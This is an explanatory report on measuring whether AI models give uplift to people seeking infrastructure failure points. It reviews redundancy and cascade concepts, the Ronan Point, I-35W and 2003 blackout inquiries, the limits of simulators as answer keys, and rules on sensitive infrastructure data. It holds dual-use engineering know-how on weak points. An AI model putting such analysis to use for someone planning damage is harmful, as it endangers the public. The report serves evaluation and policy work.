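# Evaluating whether AI models help people find structural failure points in infrastructure

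## What is a structural failure point, and why do engineers look for one?

A structural failure point is a part of a structure or network whose loss would cause damage well beyond that part. It might be a wall in a block of flats, a steel plate in a bridge or a transmission line in a power grid. Engineers look for such parts when they design, inspect and operate infrastructure, to strengthen them, monitor them closely or provide backups. A person who wanted to cause damage could use the same knowledge. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain engineering and do some of its calculations, so governments and AI developers have reason to ask whether a model would make that person's search easier. Answering that question first requires knowing what engineers mean by a failure point and how well they find them without AI.

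### Load paths, redundancy and robustness

Every load on a building has to reach the ground. The weight of a person on an upper floor passes into the floor slab, then into a beam or wall, and down through the storeys below to the foundations. Engineers call this route a load path. A structure has redundancy if it has spare paths for the load when one component fails. A three-legged stool falls over when a leg breaks, but a six-legged table usually stays up, provided the remaining legs are strong enough for the extra weight and the tabletop is stiff enough to pass it across to them.

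Robustness is the ability of a system to suffer local damage without disproportionate consequences. A building can be strong enough to withstand any storm its designers planned for and still lack robustness, if losing one wall would bring down the floors above it. Engineers use the term "progressive collapse" when a local failure spreads from part to part until much of the structure falls.

The extreme case is a single point of failure, a component with no substitute, whose loss alone stops the system. Many failure points do have substitutes, but the substitutes cannot carry the lost component's load, so they fail too.

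Power grids behave in a similar way, only faster. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that electricity divides itself among all the available lines according to the laws of physics. With few exceptions, operators cannot choose which lines it takes. When a line fails, its share of the power moves at once to the others. If that overloads one of them, it disconnects too, and the remaining lines have to carry still more. A chain of failures in which each makes the next more likely is called a cascade.

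Suppose three identical lines feed a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. The city draws 240, so each line carries 80 and every reading in the control room looks normal. Then one line fails, and the other two have to carry 120 each, more than they safely can. One of them disconnects, the last line has to carry the full 240, and the city loses power. Engineers guard against this by limiting the total load to 200, so that if one line fails, the other two carry 100 each and the city keeps its power.

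Grid engineers use the word contingency for the assumed loss of one or more components, studied in advance. Under the N-1 criterion, a grid with N major components must keep working after the loss of any one of them. After each loss, the rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could survive the next one. In the example, with two lines left, operators would have to bring the total down to 100 megawatts or find another source of supply. The Task Force noted that a few areas plan for two losses at once, for instance where two lines share a structure and one lightning strike could disable both.

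### Three failures and the rules that followed

Much of this thinking became law only after a collapse or a blackout. Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in the London Borough of Newham, had load-bearing walls and floors made of large prefabricated concrete panels. On 16 May 1968, leaking gas exploded in a flat on the 18th floor. Anthony Greenwood, the housing minister, reported the public inquiry's findings to Parliament that November (Hansard, 1968). The explosion blew out load-bearing panels in an outer wall. Other components then failed, and the whole south-east corner of the block collapsed, both above and below the flat. The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* (2018) gives the toll as four dead and 17 injured, while London Museum's *Built to fail* puts the deaths at five and describes the blast as relatively minor.

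The inquiry concluded that the spread of the collapse was inherent in the design. The museum's account mentions shortcuts in construction, but the inquiry did not blame workmanship for how the building behaved. It recommended steel ties strong enough to hold the panels together at the joints, and a layout that could carry the load another way if a part failed. The block had formally met the by-laws of the day. Greenwood told MPs that the designers, the professional bodies and government departments, including his own, had all failed to appreciate the danger. According to Building's *What went wrong and why*, the inquiry found that most structural engineers working on tall blocks of this type had never considered progressive collapse.

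The government promised an urgent revision of the Building Regulations and expected to have up to 200 other blocks appraised. Later versions of the rule, now called Regulation A3, widened the duty. One revision ended a blanket exemption for buildings of four storeys or fewer, as New Steel Construction's *Collapse rules progress to a higher level* reported. It also required designers of the largest buildings, those above 15 storeys or 5,000 square metres, to carry out a risk assessment covering both normal and abnormal hazards.

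Unlike at Ronan Point, people had spent years looking for a failure point on the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis, but they looked in the wrong place. The bridge collapsed shortly after 6 p.m. on 1 August 2007. About 1,000 feet of it fell with 111 vehicles on it, and a long stretch of the main span dropped 108 feet into the Mississippi. Thirteen people died and 145 were injured. An attack seemed possible at first, and by the next day the authorities had declared the area a crime scene.

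The cause was a design error from the 1960s. In *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced it to the gusset plates, the metal plates that join the members of a truss. Some of these plates had too little capacity for the expected loads even when the bridge was new. They held for 40 years while renovations made the bridge heavier, with a thicker deck in 1977 and bigger barriers and railings in 1998. On the day of the collapse, traffic and a concentrated load of construction equipment and materials pushed the total load past what the plates could take.

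The damage spread so far because the bridge was "non-load-path-redundant", meaning that the fracture of one element could bring down part or all of it. The NTSB added that such a bridge is not inherently unsafe. But it has no backup if a critical element fails, so its safety depends on each of those elements being sound and being inspected.

Inspectors had visited the bridge more often than national standards required, but an inspection for rust and cracks would not be expected to reveal a mistake in the original calculations. Load ratings, the calculations that might have revealed the mistake, left out gusset plates because bridge owners generally assumed that designers had given the plates a wider safety margin than the members they joined. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that several plates had bowed. An inspection engineer reportedly noticed the bowing but thought it dated from construction.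 The bridge had also been rated "structurally deficient" for 16 years, for reasons unrelated to the collapse.

The NTSB, which recommends rules but does not make them, asked the Federal Highway Administration to require owners of non-redundant steel truss bridges to recalculate the bridges' capacity, including that of the gusset plates, whenever they planned changes that might significantly increase stress. It also asked the association of state highway officials, which writes the standard manuals, to include gusset plates in load ratings. Minnesota reviewed its other truss bridges and closed two, one until engineers could work out its safe capacity and the other ahead of early replacement.

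The 1967 collapse of the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio killed 46 people and led to national bridge inspection standards. A bridge collapse in Connecticut in 1983 led to a special inspection programme for "fracture-critical" members, the steel parts whose failure could bring down a bridge with no redundancy.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had not kept trees away from its transmission lines. During the afternoon, several lines touched trees and disconnected, although they were carrying no more than their normal load. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines. The N-1 criterion exists for this situation, and the operators should have readjusted the system after the first loss. But their monitoring tools had failed, and they did not realize how weak the system had become. The regional body that oversaw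 them was working partly from out-of-date data. The Task Force also found an earlier cause, which was that FirstEnergy had not properly studied how losing several components would affect its network.

Just after 4:05 in the afternoon, the failures began to spread faster than people could respond. Lines and generators disconnected automatically, which protected the equipment but widened the blackout. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The outage affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and parts of the United States did not get power back for four days. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Areas that separated from the unstable part of the network kept all or most of their power if they had enough generation of their own.

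Until then the industry's reliability rules had been voluntary. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the industry had set up in 1968 after an earlier blackout, relied on peer pressure. The Task Force made 46 recommendations and said the most important was for Congress to make compliance mandatory and enforceable. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then put NERC in charge of writing standards with legal force. By August 2023 there were more than 80 standards, including one that requires trees to be kept away from transmission lines. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces the idea of mandatory rules to draft bills from as early as 1998, and credits the 2003 blackout with much of the political pressure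 to pass one.

Some failures do not start from a single weak part. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by a panel of 49 experts published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the outage to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and a cascade of generator disconnections. Even a complete list of critical components would probably have given little warning.

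### The search as routine work

Rules like these have made looking for failure points a routine part of engineering. The designer of a large building in England must consider what would happen if part of it failed. For bridges, 23 CFR part 650, the US federal regulation on inspection, now uses the term "nonredundant steel tension member" for what engineers used to call a fracture-critical one. This is a main steel member that is at least partly in tension, has no redundancy of any kind, and may bring down some or all of the bridge if it fails. These members are inspected more closely than the rest. In Texas, an inspector must come within arm's length of them, typically every 24 months, according to *Section 7*, TxDOT's guidance on these members. The federal rule, as published in the Federal Register (2022), also requires bridge owners to send the highway administration written reports of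 any critical findings.

Grid operators search for failure points almost continuously. The Task Force described studies of what the system would do if a component failed, ranging from long-term assessments through season-ahead, day-ahead and hour-ahead analysis to real-time checks. The standards also cover deliberate damage. FERC explains that one of them requires the protection of facilities whose loss to a physical attack could disrupt the grid.

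The three older cases also suggest how much such a search can miss. Ronan Point's engineers had not thought about the problem, the people responsible for I-35W had left the decisive part out of their calculations, and FirstEnergy did not understand the limits of its own network. All of them had drawings, data and access that no outsider would have. These cases probably make the profession look worse at finding failure points than it is, because they all led to inquiries, and a weakness that engineers find and repair in time rarely does. Still, they are a reason to doubt that failure points are obvious to anyone who looks, and to want better tools for finding them.

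### Dual-use knowledge and uplift

Knowledge that can be used for both protection and harm is dual-use, and the people who protect infrastructure have long had to manage this risk. The Task Force made 46 recommendations, including clearer criteria for identifying the facilities most important to the grid's operation and procedures to prevent the inappropriate disclosure of information. Operators needed to know more about their own weak points while being careful about who else learned of them.

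An AI model that can reason about structures and networks might help a bridge inspector notice a plate that everyone else had left out of the calculations, but it might also help a saboteur. Its fluency on the subject doesn't show how much it would help either of them. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much having an AI model changes what a person can achieve. They compare this with the counterfactual baseline, which is what the same person would have achieved without the model, using search engines, libraries and other available means.

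A motivated person can already learn a fair amount about structural failure points without an AI model. The principles of redundancy are standard engineering, and anyone can read the official findings on Ronan Point, I-35W and the 2003 blackout. Governments can reduce this baseline somewhat by limiting what they publish about particular facilities. A model that accurately repeats a textbook may produce an alarming transcript and still provide almost no uplift. A model could provide much more if it corrected a beginner's mistakes, or did in an afternoon what would otherwise take a trained engineer. To measure uplift, evaluators need to compare people who have the model with people who do not.

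## Why is it hard to predict which failures will spread?

To compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, an evaluator must be able to mark their answers. This is simple for many engineering questions, because anyone with the right formula will get the same value for the bending of a beam or the current in a line. It is much harder to determine whether the loss of one part would spread to others. Specialists with full drawings and good software can disagree, and they cannot test their predictions by breaking a bridge that people are using. Evaluators therefore have very little "ground truth", or known correct answers, for these questions.

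### Strength that the calculations leave out

An engineer who designs a bridge has to show that it is safe, which is easier than predicting how it would break. Simplifications that err on the side of caution are acceptable for showing safety. For instance, designers of steel trusses conventionally treat the joints as pins that let the bars turn freely, so that each bar only pushes or pulls. Reyes-Suárez, Buitrago and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent resistance mechanisms of steel truss bridges after critical failures* that the riveted joints of real truss bridges are stiff and can usually resist a good deal of bending. A bridge that has lost a bar may therefore stay up in ways that its designers never calculated.

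To measure this hidden strength, the researchers built a steel copy of one span of a railway bridge, 3.5 times smaller than the real one, and fitted it with 80 strain gauges and 14 displacement sensors. In each of nine tests they disabled part of the span, loaded it and recorded how the forces moved, then repaired the damage before the next test. The load represented unfavourable but normal traffic, with an allowance for the jolt of a sudden break. The span held under this load every time, and in the last test they kept adding load until it collapsed. They checked a computer simulation against the measurements, ran it for 222 cases of damage, and followed a set of ten cases to collapse. The damaged bridge could carry between 1.8 and 3.0 times its operating load.

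This large margin comes mostly from the simulation, since the researchers tested only one damaged span to collapse in the laboratory. The specimen was also probably in better condition than many old bridges, because its steel was new and every joint had a full-strength weld. Some of the alternative routes for the load work only if the joints can transfer bending. The I-35W bridge was also a steel truss, and its weakness was at the joints. Two bridges with the same layout could respond very differently to the same damage, depending on the construction and current condition of their joints.

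Real bridges also vary in how they respond to damage. *Our Pont3 project work in Nature*, a page by the research group B-Resilient, contrasts the collapse of I-35W with a bridge that stayed up despite a major fracture that went undetected for a long time. Reyes-Suárez and colleagues write that it is still unclear why an initial failure spreads in some truss bridges and barely matters in others. Test data are scarce because researchers can rarely damage a bridge in service and laboratory specimens are expensive.

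Engineers know more about buildings, after decades of research into what happens when a column fails, but one of their main remedies can make a collapse worse. Current guidance, like the Ronan Point inquiry, favours strong connections so that the rest of the structure can carry the load of a lost part. If the initial loss is large enough to bring down part of the building anyway, these connections can let the falling part drag down the rest.

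Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024), in *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*, tested a design meant to avoid this. They built a two-storey precast concrete building, 15 metres by 12, with extra-strong columns. Its connections were strong enough to share out the load after a small loss, but weak enough to break before the columns did. They loaded part of the building with more than 8,000 sandbags, to almost twice the load that European standards specify for accidents. They then gradually removed two columns, a more severe loss than building codes consider, and nothing fell. When they suddenly removed a third, part of the building came down, but the collapse stopped at the planned border and the rest stayed standing, with permanent damage.

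The researchers also concluded that a conventional design with full-strength connections would have collapsed completely. They simulated this design rather than building it, and assumed, among other things, that the concrete bonds perfectly to its steel bars and that the column bases cannot move. There is good reason to take the simulation seriously, because it correctly predicted the partial collapse before the physical test. But the tested building broke where its designers meant it to, and a simulation is probably more likely to be wrong about a building without a planned border.

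Makoond and colleagues had also tested samples of the concrete and steel they used, an advantage engineers rarely have with an old building. Even with such test results, few practising engineers could repeat the exercise. Simulations of this quality are not in common use, according to ZME Science's *How a lizard tail inspired a new building system that sheds parts*. Jose Adam, one of the researchers, told the site that the team was working on simpler design procedures.

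### Small differences in a grid

A grid operator usually has good records of what is connected to what, but the outcome of a failure also depends on conditions that change from hour to hour. Take again the city with three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, and suppose it draws 196. If one line fails, the other two carry 98 each and the city keeps its power. But if hot, still weather has lowered each line's safe limit to 97, one of the two remaining lines disconnects, the last has to carry all 196, and the city loses power. An operator who still assumed a limit of 100 would predict no blackout, because of an error of about 3%.

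The real limits of equipment are similarly uncertain. A calculation based on rated capacity would have found nothing wrong with the FirstEnergy lines that touched trees in 2003, because they were loaded below their ratings.

Protection devices, which automatically disconnect lines and generators before they suffer damage, also make prediction harder. Many may act within seconds of each other. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) explains that a small change in their timing can alter which devices act and in what order, and so change the path of the cascade. Its method first checks whether this uncertainty matters for the failure in question. If it does, the engineer runs many more simulations with randomly varied settings to estimate the likely paths and their average consequences.

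Operators are harder to simulate than equipment. A working group of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional association, notes in *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni and colleagues, 2016) that operators' poor awareness of the state of the grid contributed to large disturbances in Europe in 2006 and in North America in 2003 and 2011. Operators who act in time can also stop a blackout from spreading. Anyone who builds a simulator has to assume something about how operators will act, even if only that they will do nothing.

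Demand changes through the day, and it also responds to the failure itself, because some equipment draws less power when the voltage falls. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) tested how much this response matters by running 1,200 randomly chosen pairs of line failures through a detailed simulator of a large grid, under different assumptions about how demand reacts to voltage. The average loss of supply ranged from 644 to 889 megawatts, depending on the assumption. Nearly all of this loss came from the roughly 3% of runs in which the software could not solve its equations, which it counts as total blackouts. A blackout predicted by such a tool is therefore sometimes a sign of a numerical failure, and the researchers acknowledged that counting runs this way may exaggerate how often very large blackouts occur.

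It can be hard to predict even whether a change will raise or lower the risk of a cascade. *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Cotilla-Sanchez, 2024) cites earlier work in which the risk was sometimes higher when demand was lower.

### How far the experts' tools agree

Even when researchers can't determine the true course of a cascade, they can check whether different tools predict the same one. Song and colleagues gave their detailed simulator and a simpler one the same 336 pairs of initial failures, which earlier work had linked to large blackouts. They measured agreement by dividing the number of lines that failed as a consequence in both simulations by the number that failed in either. For example, if one tool predicts the loss of lines A, B and C and the other predicts B, C, D and E, they share two of five lines, an agreement of 40%. The average agreement was 19%. It rose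 to 35% when the researchers counted only the first ten failures in each cascade, and in a few cases the two tools matched exactly. The detailed simulator's average blackout was almost eight times as large as the simpler one's, partly because of the unsolved equations.

Cotilla-Sanchez made a similar comparison on a smaller, standard test grid. The two simulators share much of their code and were set to treat overloaded lines the same way, but the more detailed one included kinds of protection that the simpler one lacked. Their average agreement across 103 cascades was 27%, ranging from 56% when two lines had failed at the start to 17% when three had. However, the simulators largely agreed on which lines were most important, so tools that predict different paths for a cascade may still give similar answers to less detailed questions.

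That is encouraging, but closely related models are likely to share mistakes. In *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) ran several widely used tools on the same test grid and found common trends but also discrepancies. They warned that engineers' recommendations can depend on which tool they use.

The disagreement can be wider when researchers represent the grid differently. By 2010, two papers based on similar data had reached opposite conclusions about what made the US grid vulnerable, and this line of research had drawn attention from government and the press. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared simple network models, which record only what is connected to what, with a model that includes the physics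 of power flow. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with the locations removed, and a standard test case. The results followed some similar trends on average, but they were only mildly correlated in individual simulations, and the rankings disagreed. The physical model was also simplified, with approximate equations and a rough representation of what operators do.

Predictions seem to be better near the start of a cascade. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a fast screening method tested on 185 events in four benchmark grids. The method flagged all 55 dangerous events. Of the 130 disconnections it predicted for the first round of failures, 124 also occurred in a slower, more detailed simulation, but it predicted too many in later rounds.

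### What an evaluator can mark

An evaluator who tests an AI model on such questions needs an answer key, and for a grid the key will nearly always come from one of these simulators. Checking the simulator against real blackouts is only partly useful. Bialek and colleagues explain that complete data from past cascades rarely become public. Engineers can tune a simulator until it reproduces a particular blackout, but this does not show that it will predict the next one correctly. Similar initial failures can end differently on the same grid on different days, and two properly validated tools can give different sequences for the same trigger. The working group therefore suggests asking whether an experienced engineer would find a simulated sequence plausible, or comparing the statistics of many simulated and real cascades. These are sensible ways to judge a simulator, but they don't give an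 evaluator the right answer for a particular failure.

In Song and colleagues' comparison, two specialist simulators agreed with each other by no more than 35% on average, even over the first ten failures. An AI model whose list of expected line failures after a given loss agrees with the answer key by 35% has done at least as well by that measure. Unless evaluators know how well expert tools agree on the same question, they can't tell whether a low score means the AI model is wrong or only that it resembles a different simulator. A high score can also mislead, because an AI model trained on the papers and code behind one simulator might do very well against a key from that simulator and still be wrong about a real grid. Evaluators also have to count false alarms, since an AI model that calls every component critical will never miss a critical one.

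The user of an AI model is usually less able than the evaluator to check its answers, and may have no way to tell when a confident, fluent answer is wrong. A utility's engineers can run a second simulator, look at measurements and ask the operators what they would do. A bridge owner can send an inspector to look at the joints. Owners need these checks because trusting a wrong answer may lead them to spend money strengthening the wrong part. An outsider has few such checks, which limits how far a malicious user could rely on an AI model's answers, but I would not want to rely on this as a safeguard.

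 A person can do harm while acting on a wrong answer, and a rough answer can be useful without getting the whole path right.

An evaluator can mark some answers with reasonable confidence, because engineers broadly agree on how to calculate power flows and the immediate effects of a standard contingency. Invented test systems also help because the evaluator knows every input, although the outcome still comes from a simulator. For the later stages of a cascade or a collapse, it would be fairer to check whether the AI model's answer falls within the range given by several expert tools and whether it states its uncertainty realistically. Scores are hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports which simulator produced the answer key and how closely other tools agree with it.

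## How much information about infrastructure is public, and what difference does that make?

The counterfactual baseline, or what a person could achieve without an AI model, depends partly on what governments, companies and researchers publish. Nautical charts, satellite images, regulatory filings and engineering textbooks all contain information about infrastructure, and most are public for good reasons. It is harder to establish how much they would help someone who wanted to cause damage.

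### What RAND found in 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed maps and other data from their websites hurriedly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey wanted a sounder basis for such decisions, so they turned to RAND, a US research institute. *Mapping the Risks*, which RAND published in 2004, covers geospatial information, meaning any information tied to a place, from an aerial photograph to a written description of a site.

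The researchers used a range of hypothetical attacks to work out what an attacker would need to know. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, in 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information. From these they picked 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. They also checked whether the same information was available from more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities, local authorities and private citizens.

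The researchers rated each of the 629 datasets on whether it would be useful to an attacker and whether it was unique, meaning that the attacker could not readily get the same information another way. Fewer than 6% (at most 37) seemed potentially useful. Fewer than 1% (at most six) seemed both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those or put them behind passwords. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attack.

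The researchers deliberately picked datasets that looked sensitive, so the share among all federal data was probably even lower. But the ratings were the researchers' own judgements, and nobody tested what a person could do with the data. RAND said it could not rule out that public federal data gave attackers a special benefit. The survey is also more than 20 years old. Satellite images and online maps are far more common now, so even fewer federal datasets are likely to be unique, but attackers have more information overall.

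RAND's distinction between abundant and scarce information has held up better over time than its percentages. Information about which sites exist and where they are was abundant, so restricting one source would achieve little, but detailed, current information about a particular site's layout, weaknesses and security was scarce. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a short version of the study, explains that attackers would probably look beyond maps for such details, for instance to textbooks or people who know how that type of facility works.

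An AI model can explain textbook material and, up to a point, stand in for an expert, but it cannot supply current details that nobody has published. If a task depends on such details, a person with a model should do about as badly as a person with a search engine. The model could help much more if the facts are public and the person only lacks the training to understand them.

RAND thought that restricting locations achieves little, but it also made an exception for information that reveals where a vulnerability is if that vulnerability is not obvious or widely known. Many structural failure points are of this kind. Anyone could see the I-35W bridge, but even its inspectors did not recognize the weakness in its gusset plates.

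For a dataset that is both useful and unique, RAND advised officials to weigh the security benefit of restricting it against the harm to society. Boat crews need accurate charts, people who live near a gas pipeline need to know where it runs, and emergency services need up-to-date maps. Some laws also require publication. RAND found no accepted, in-depth studies of the value of public access, so officials would have to rely largely on judgement to estimate it.

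### What the rules keep back

Much of the scarce information about US energy infrastructure falls into a legal category called critical energy/electric infrastructure information, or CEII, which FERC administers. *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the category to include specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could be useful to someone planning an attack. The definition excludes information that only gives a facility's general location, which is roughly the same distinction that RAND made. CEII is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and from similar state and local laws.

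A company that requests this protection for a document it files with FERC has to justify the request and separate the sensitive parts from the rest. FERC's *CEII Filing Guide* warns companies not to use the category to withhold information that poses no risk of attack. A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. Even after the designation lapses, the document isn't public until an official decides to release it.

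A facility's owner can get CEII about it directly from FERC staff, and federal employees can get CEII for their work if they sign an agreement to protect it. Landowners can see detailed maps of a project that crosses their property. Anyone else has to sign a non-disclosure agreement and explain why they need the information, why they can't do without it, and whether something less sensitive would be enough. An official then weighs their need against the sensitivity of the material, and applicants can appeal a refusal. FERC also checks that each applicant is legitimate and poses no security risk, and this approval lasts for the rest of the calendar year.

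Recipients may use the material only for the purpose they gave and may discuss it only with other authorized recipients. They must store it securely and report any unauthorized disclosure. An engineer who pasted such a document into a public chatbot would probably break this agreement, so the rules may also limit how much defenders can use AI on the most relevant data. FERC's *CEII Rule* describes sanctions for its employees and certain other people who knowingly and wilfully disclose CEII without authorization.

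A company may hesitate to tell the government about a weakness in its own plant, for fear that a journalist, litigant or regulator will get hold of the report. The US protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) scheme is meant to reduce that fear. *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that if a company volunteers information that is not normally public and CISA accepts it as PCII, the government must protect it from public disclosure and may not use it directly in civil litigation or as the basis for regulation.

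Access to PCII is narrower than access to CEII. Only federal, state, local, tribal and territorial government employees and their contractors can see it, and they need training, homeland security duties and a need to know the specific information. A university researcher with no government contract can apply for CEII but not for PCII.

Architects, engineers and contractors hold a lot of detailed information about the buildings they work on. They increasingly share it through building information modelling, or BIM, in which a project's participants work with common digital information about a structure. ISO's *Organization and digitization of information about buildings and civil engineering works* (2020), usually called ISO 19650-5, is the international standard for handling such information securely. Organizations that use the standard decide what to protect and how, and it is not a secrecy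 law.

An organization that follows the standard first assesses whether the asset is sensitive. Critical national infrastructure, defence sites, landmarks and crowded places such as stadiums and transport hubs always count as sensitive. The organization must also consider its neighbours, because a survey for one project can reveal unpublished details about someone else's tunnels or cables. If anything is sensitive, the organization draws up a security strategy and limits access to sensitive information to people with a legitimate need for it. The standard recommends starting as early as possible in the planning. It also warns that recovering all of the information is "virtually impossible" once it has become public.

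ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and confirmed it without a new edition, so its text predates the spread of AI chatbots.

CPNI's *Security-Minded approach to Open and Shared Data* (2020), from the UK government's then adviser on protecting infrastructure, describes a "presumption to publish" public data unless there are clear reasons not to, such as privacy or national security.

### Research outside the rules

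CEII and PCII cover information that a government agency produces or receives. They do not stop a researcher from compiling sensitive information independently, as Sean Gorman did at George Mason University. Gorman began studying the physical connections of the internet in 1997 to measure their economic effects, and turned to security after September 2001. According to George Mason University (2003), he and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, combined public information from the internet with data they bought from companies to produce a detailed map of US telecommunications infrastructure. Schintler said they were mainly interested in mathematical models of networks and could have studied motorways or air traffic control instead.

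The two researchers had been showing the work to officials and companies since May 2002, and had agreed with them on guidelines for what to publish. The dispute became public in 2003. In *PhDisaster*, from the radio programme On the Media, the presenter said that Richard Clarke, a former White House official responsible for cyberterrorism, had told Gorman to hand in the dissertation for a grade and then burn it. According to Gorman, government officials and company executives wanted the government to classify the dissertation.

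Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the programme that the government had no power to do so because, except for information about nuclear weapons, it could classify only its own information. He also doubted that a terrorist would need a dissertation to find a vulnerability, and called the desire for absolute security "neurotic". But he accepted that the government should be able to suppress some information, such as how to produce biological weapons, and presumed that Gorman was right to keep the map in secure storage.

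The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took a similar middle position. Its spokesman was pleased that Gorman and the university would not publish the full report, because someone could use it to cause harm, but he said such research should be done. Gorman received his doctorate in 2004. Rappaport recounts in *On the Map*, a university magazine article, that Gorman had assured DHS he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006 Gorman and two professors founded a mapping company, and DHS became one of its main clients.

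The alarm over a Chinese paper a few years later had less basis. In 2009 Wang Jianwei, a graduate engineering student in Liaoning, and his professor published "Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid". On 10 March 2010 Larry Wortzel, a military strategist and China specialist, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the paper should concern it. Representative Ed Royce reacted particularly strongly at the hearing. When the New York Times later called Wang, he was surprised to learn of the testimony, according to the Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US*. China Digital Times' *Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S* (2010) quotes Nart Villeneuve, a Canadian security researcher, who warned that treating every Chinese move as hostile "builds paranoia into the system".

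Wang explained that researchers in the field use the word "attack" when they want to see what would happen, and that the aim was to make networks safer. Independent American scientists who read the paper agreed, calling it a conventional technical exercise that nobody could use to take down a power grid, according to the part of the newspaper's report that National Review reproduced. Paul Hines, one of the researchers who had compared different models of the US grid, drew national coverage for research with more reassuring findings. The University of Vermont lists headlines such as "Why it's hard to crash the electric grid".

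Gorman's map raised a real question about publication, which the people involved settled by publishing part of the material and withholding the rest. The Chinese paper would probably have failed RAND's first test, usefulness, and its title and origin seem to have caused more alarm than its contents. A person reading an AI model's answer about cascading failures could likewise mistake routine analysis for something dangerous, because the field's vocabulary sounds threatening.

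### Taking data back

Governments sometimes decide they have published too much information about infrastructure, or simply stop publishing it. For about two decades, the US collection Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD) provided shared maps of important facilities. The Department of Homeland Security discontinued the public portal, HIFLD Open, as of 26 August 2025. Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data* describes the portal as a way for a local fire chief and a federal coordinator to look at the same map in a disaster. Academic researchers, urban planners and companies also relied on it.

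*Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (NAPSG Foundation, 2025), the slides from a webinar held a month after the closure, lists incident response and emergency management among the purposes of the data. According to the foundation's summary of the webinar, Caroline DeMay, who manages mapping for New Orleans, explained how the city had used the data for emergency response, public safety and large events, and described difficulties since the closure. The discussion also covered a call by DHS for examples of how people use the data.

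These accounts come from people who used the portal and regretted losing it, and they describe the harm without measuring it. The security benefit is just as uncertain. By RAND's reasoning, removing general locations from one source achieves little if the same facts are available elsewhere. ISO's warning also implies that data people had already copied can't be taken back.

Secrecy can still help after data has been published. Infrastructure changes, so a description of it becomes less reliable each year, and RAND found that attackers would want timely information. Withdrawing a dataset may therefore do little at first and somewhat more later, as existing copies go out of date. Emergency planners also need current data, so withdrawal harms them too. Secrecy can also protect details that nobody has published, which include much of what an attacker would find most useful.

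British officials had a similar argument about software in 2026, explicitly because of AI. Kimmich and John (2026) report in *Open by Default After AI* that NHS England, which runs England's health service, issued internal guidance in early May ordering the removal of public access to several hundred code repositories, because AI was speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities. On 14 May, the Government Digital Service and the science department published guidance reaffirming openness as the default for publicly funded code. Kimmich and John, who favour openness, object that NHS England offered no evidence that the closures had taken any meaningful advantage away from attackers.

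The case for openness is weaker for bridges and power lines than for code. A programmer can often correct a flaw within days of hearing about it, but a bridge's owner may need years to fund and complete the repair. Publishing a weakness that the owner can't quickly repair gives attackers more time to exploit it.

### When harmless facts add up

Aggregation means combining separately harmless public facts into something sensitive. If it works, an official can check every document before publication, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still release information that is sensitive when combined. RAND did not study combining data from different sources, but accepted that an attacker might gain more from combined pieces than from each one separately. Its figure of less than 1% applies to datasets rated one at a time. The 629 datasets can form 197,506 pairs, and although the great majority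 would be of no interest, no team could review them all by hand.

Gorman's map is the best evidence here that aggregating data can produce something officials want to protect, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can do it with little time, money or help. Gorman had years to work on it, a university's support and expert colleagues, and some of the data was not free. Nobody tested whether the finished map would have helped an attacker.

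AI could reduce the labour of gathering public information. Suppose someone wants to compile an overview of a region's infrastructure from 200 public documents. If each takes half an hour to read, the work takes 100 hours. If an AI model extracts the relevant facts and the person spends three minutes checking each document, it takes 10 hours. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, remarked that the results of its covert test of AI models contained no new information. However, a person can still benefit from a faster or clearer synthesis of existing information.

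The model may save less time in practice. If it misreads one document in 20, ten of the 200 entries are wrong, and the person has to find out which. A missing fact is a bigger obstacle, because faster reading does not help if none of the documents contain it. Knowing where things are is also not enough to predict which failure would spread, and even specialists with good data disagree about that.

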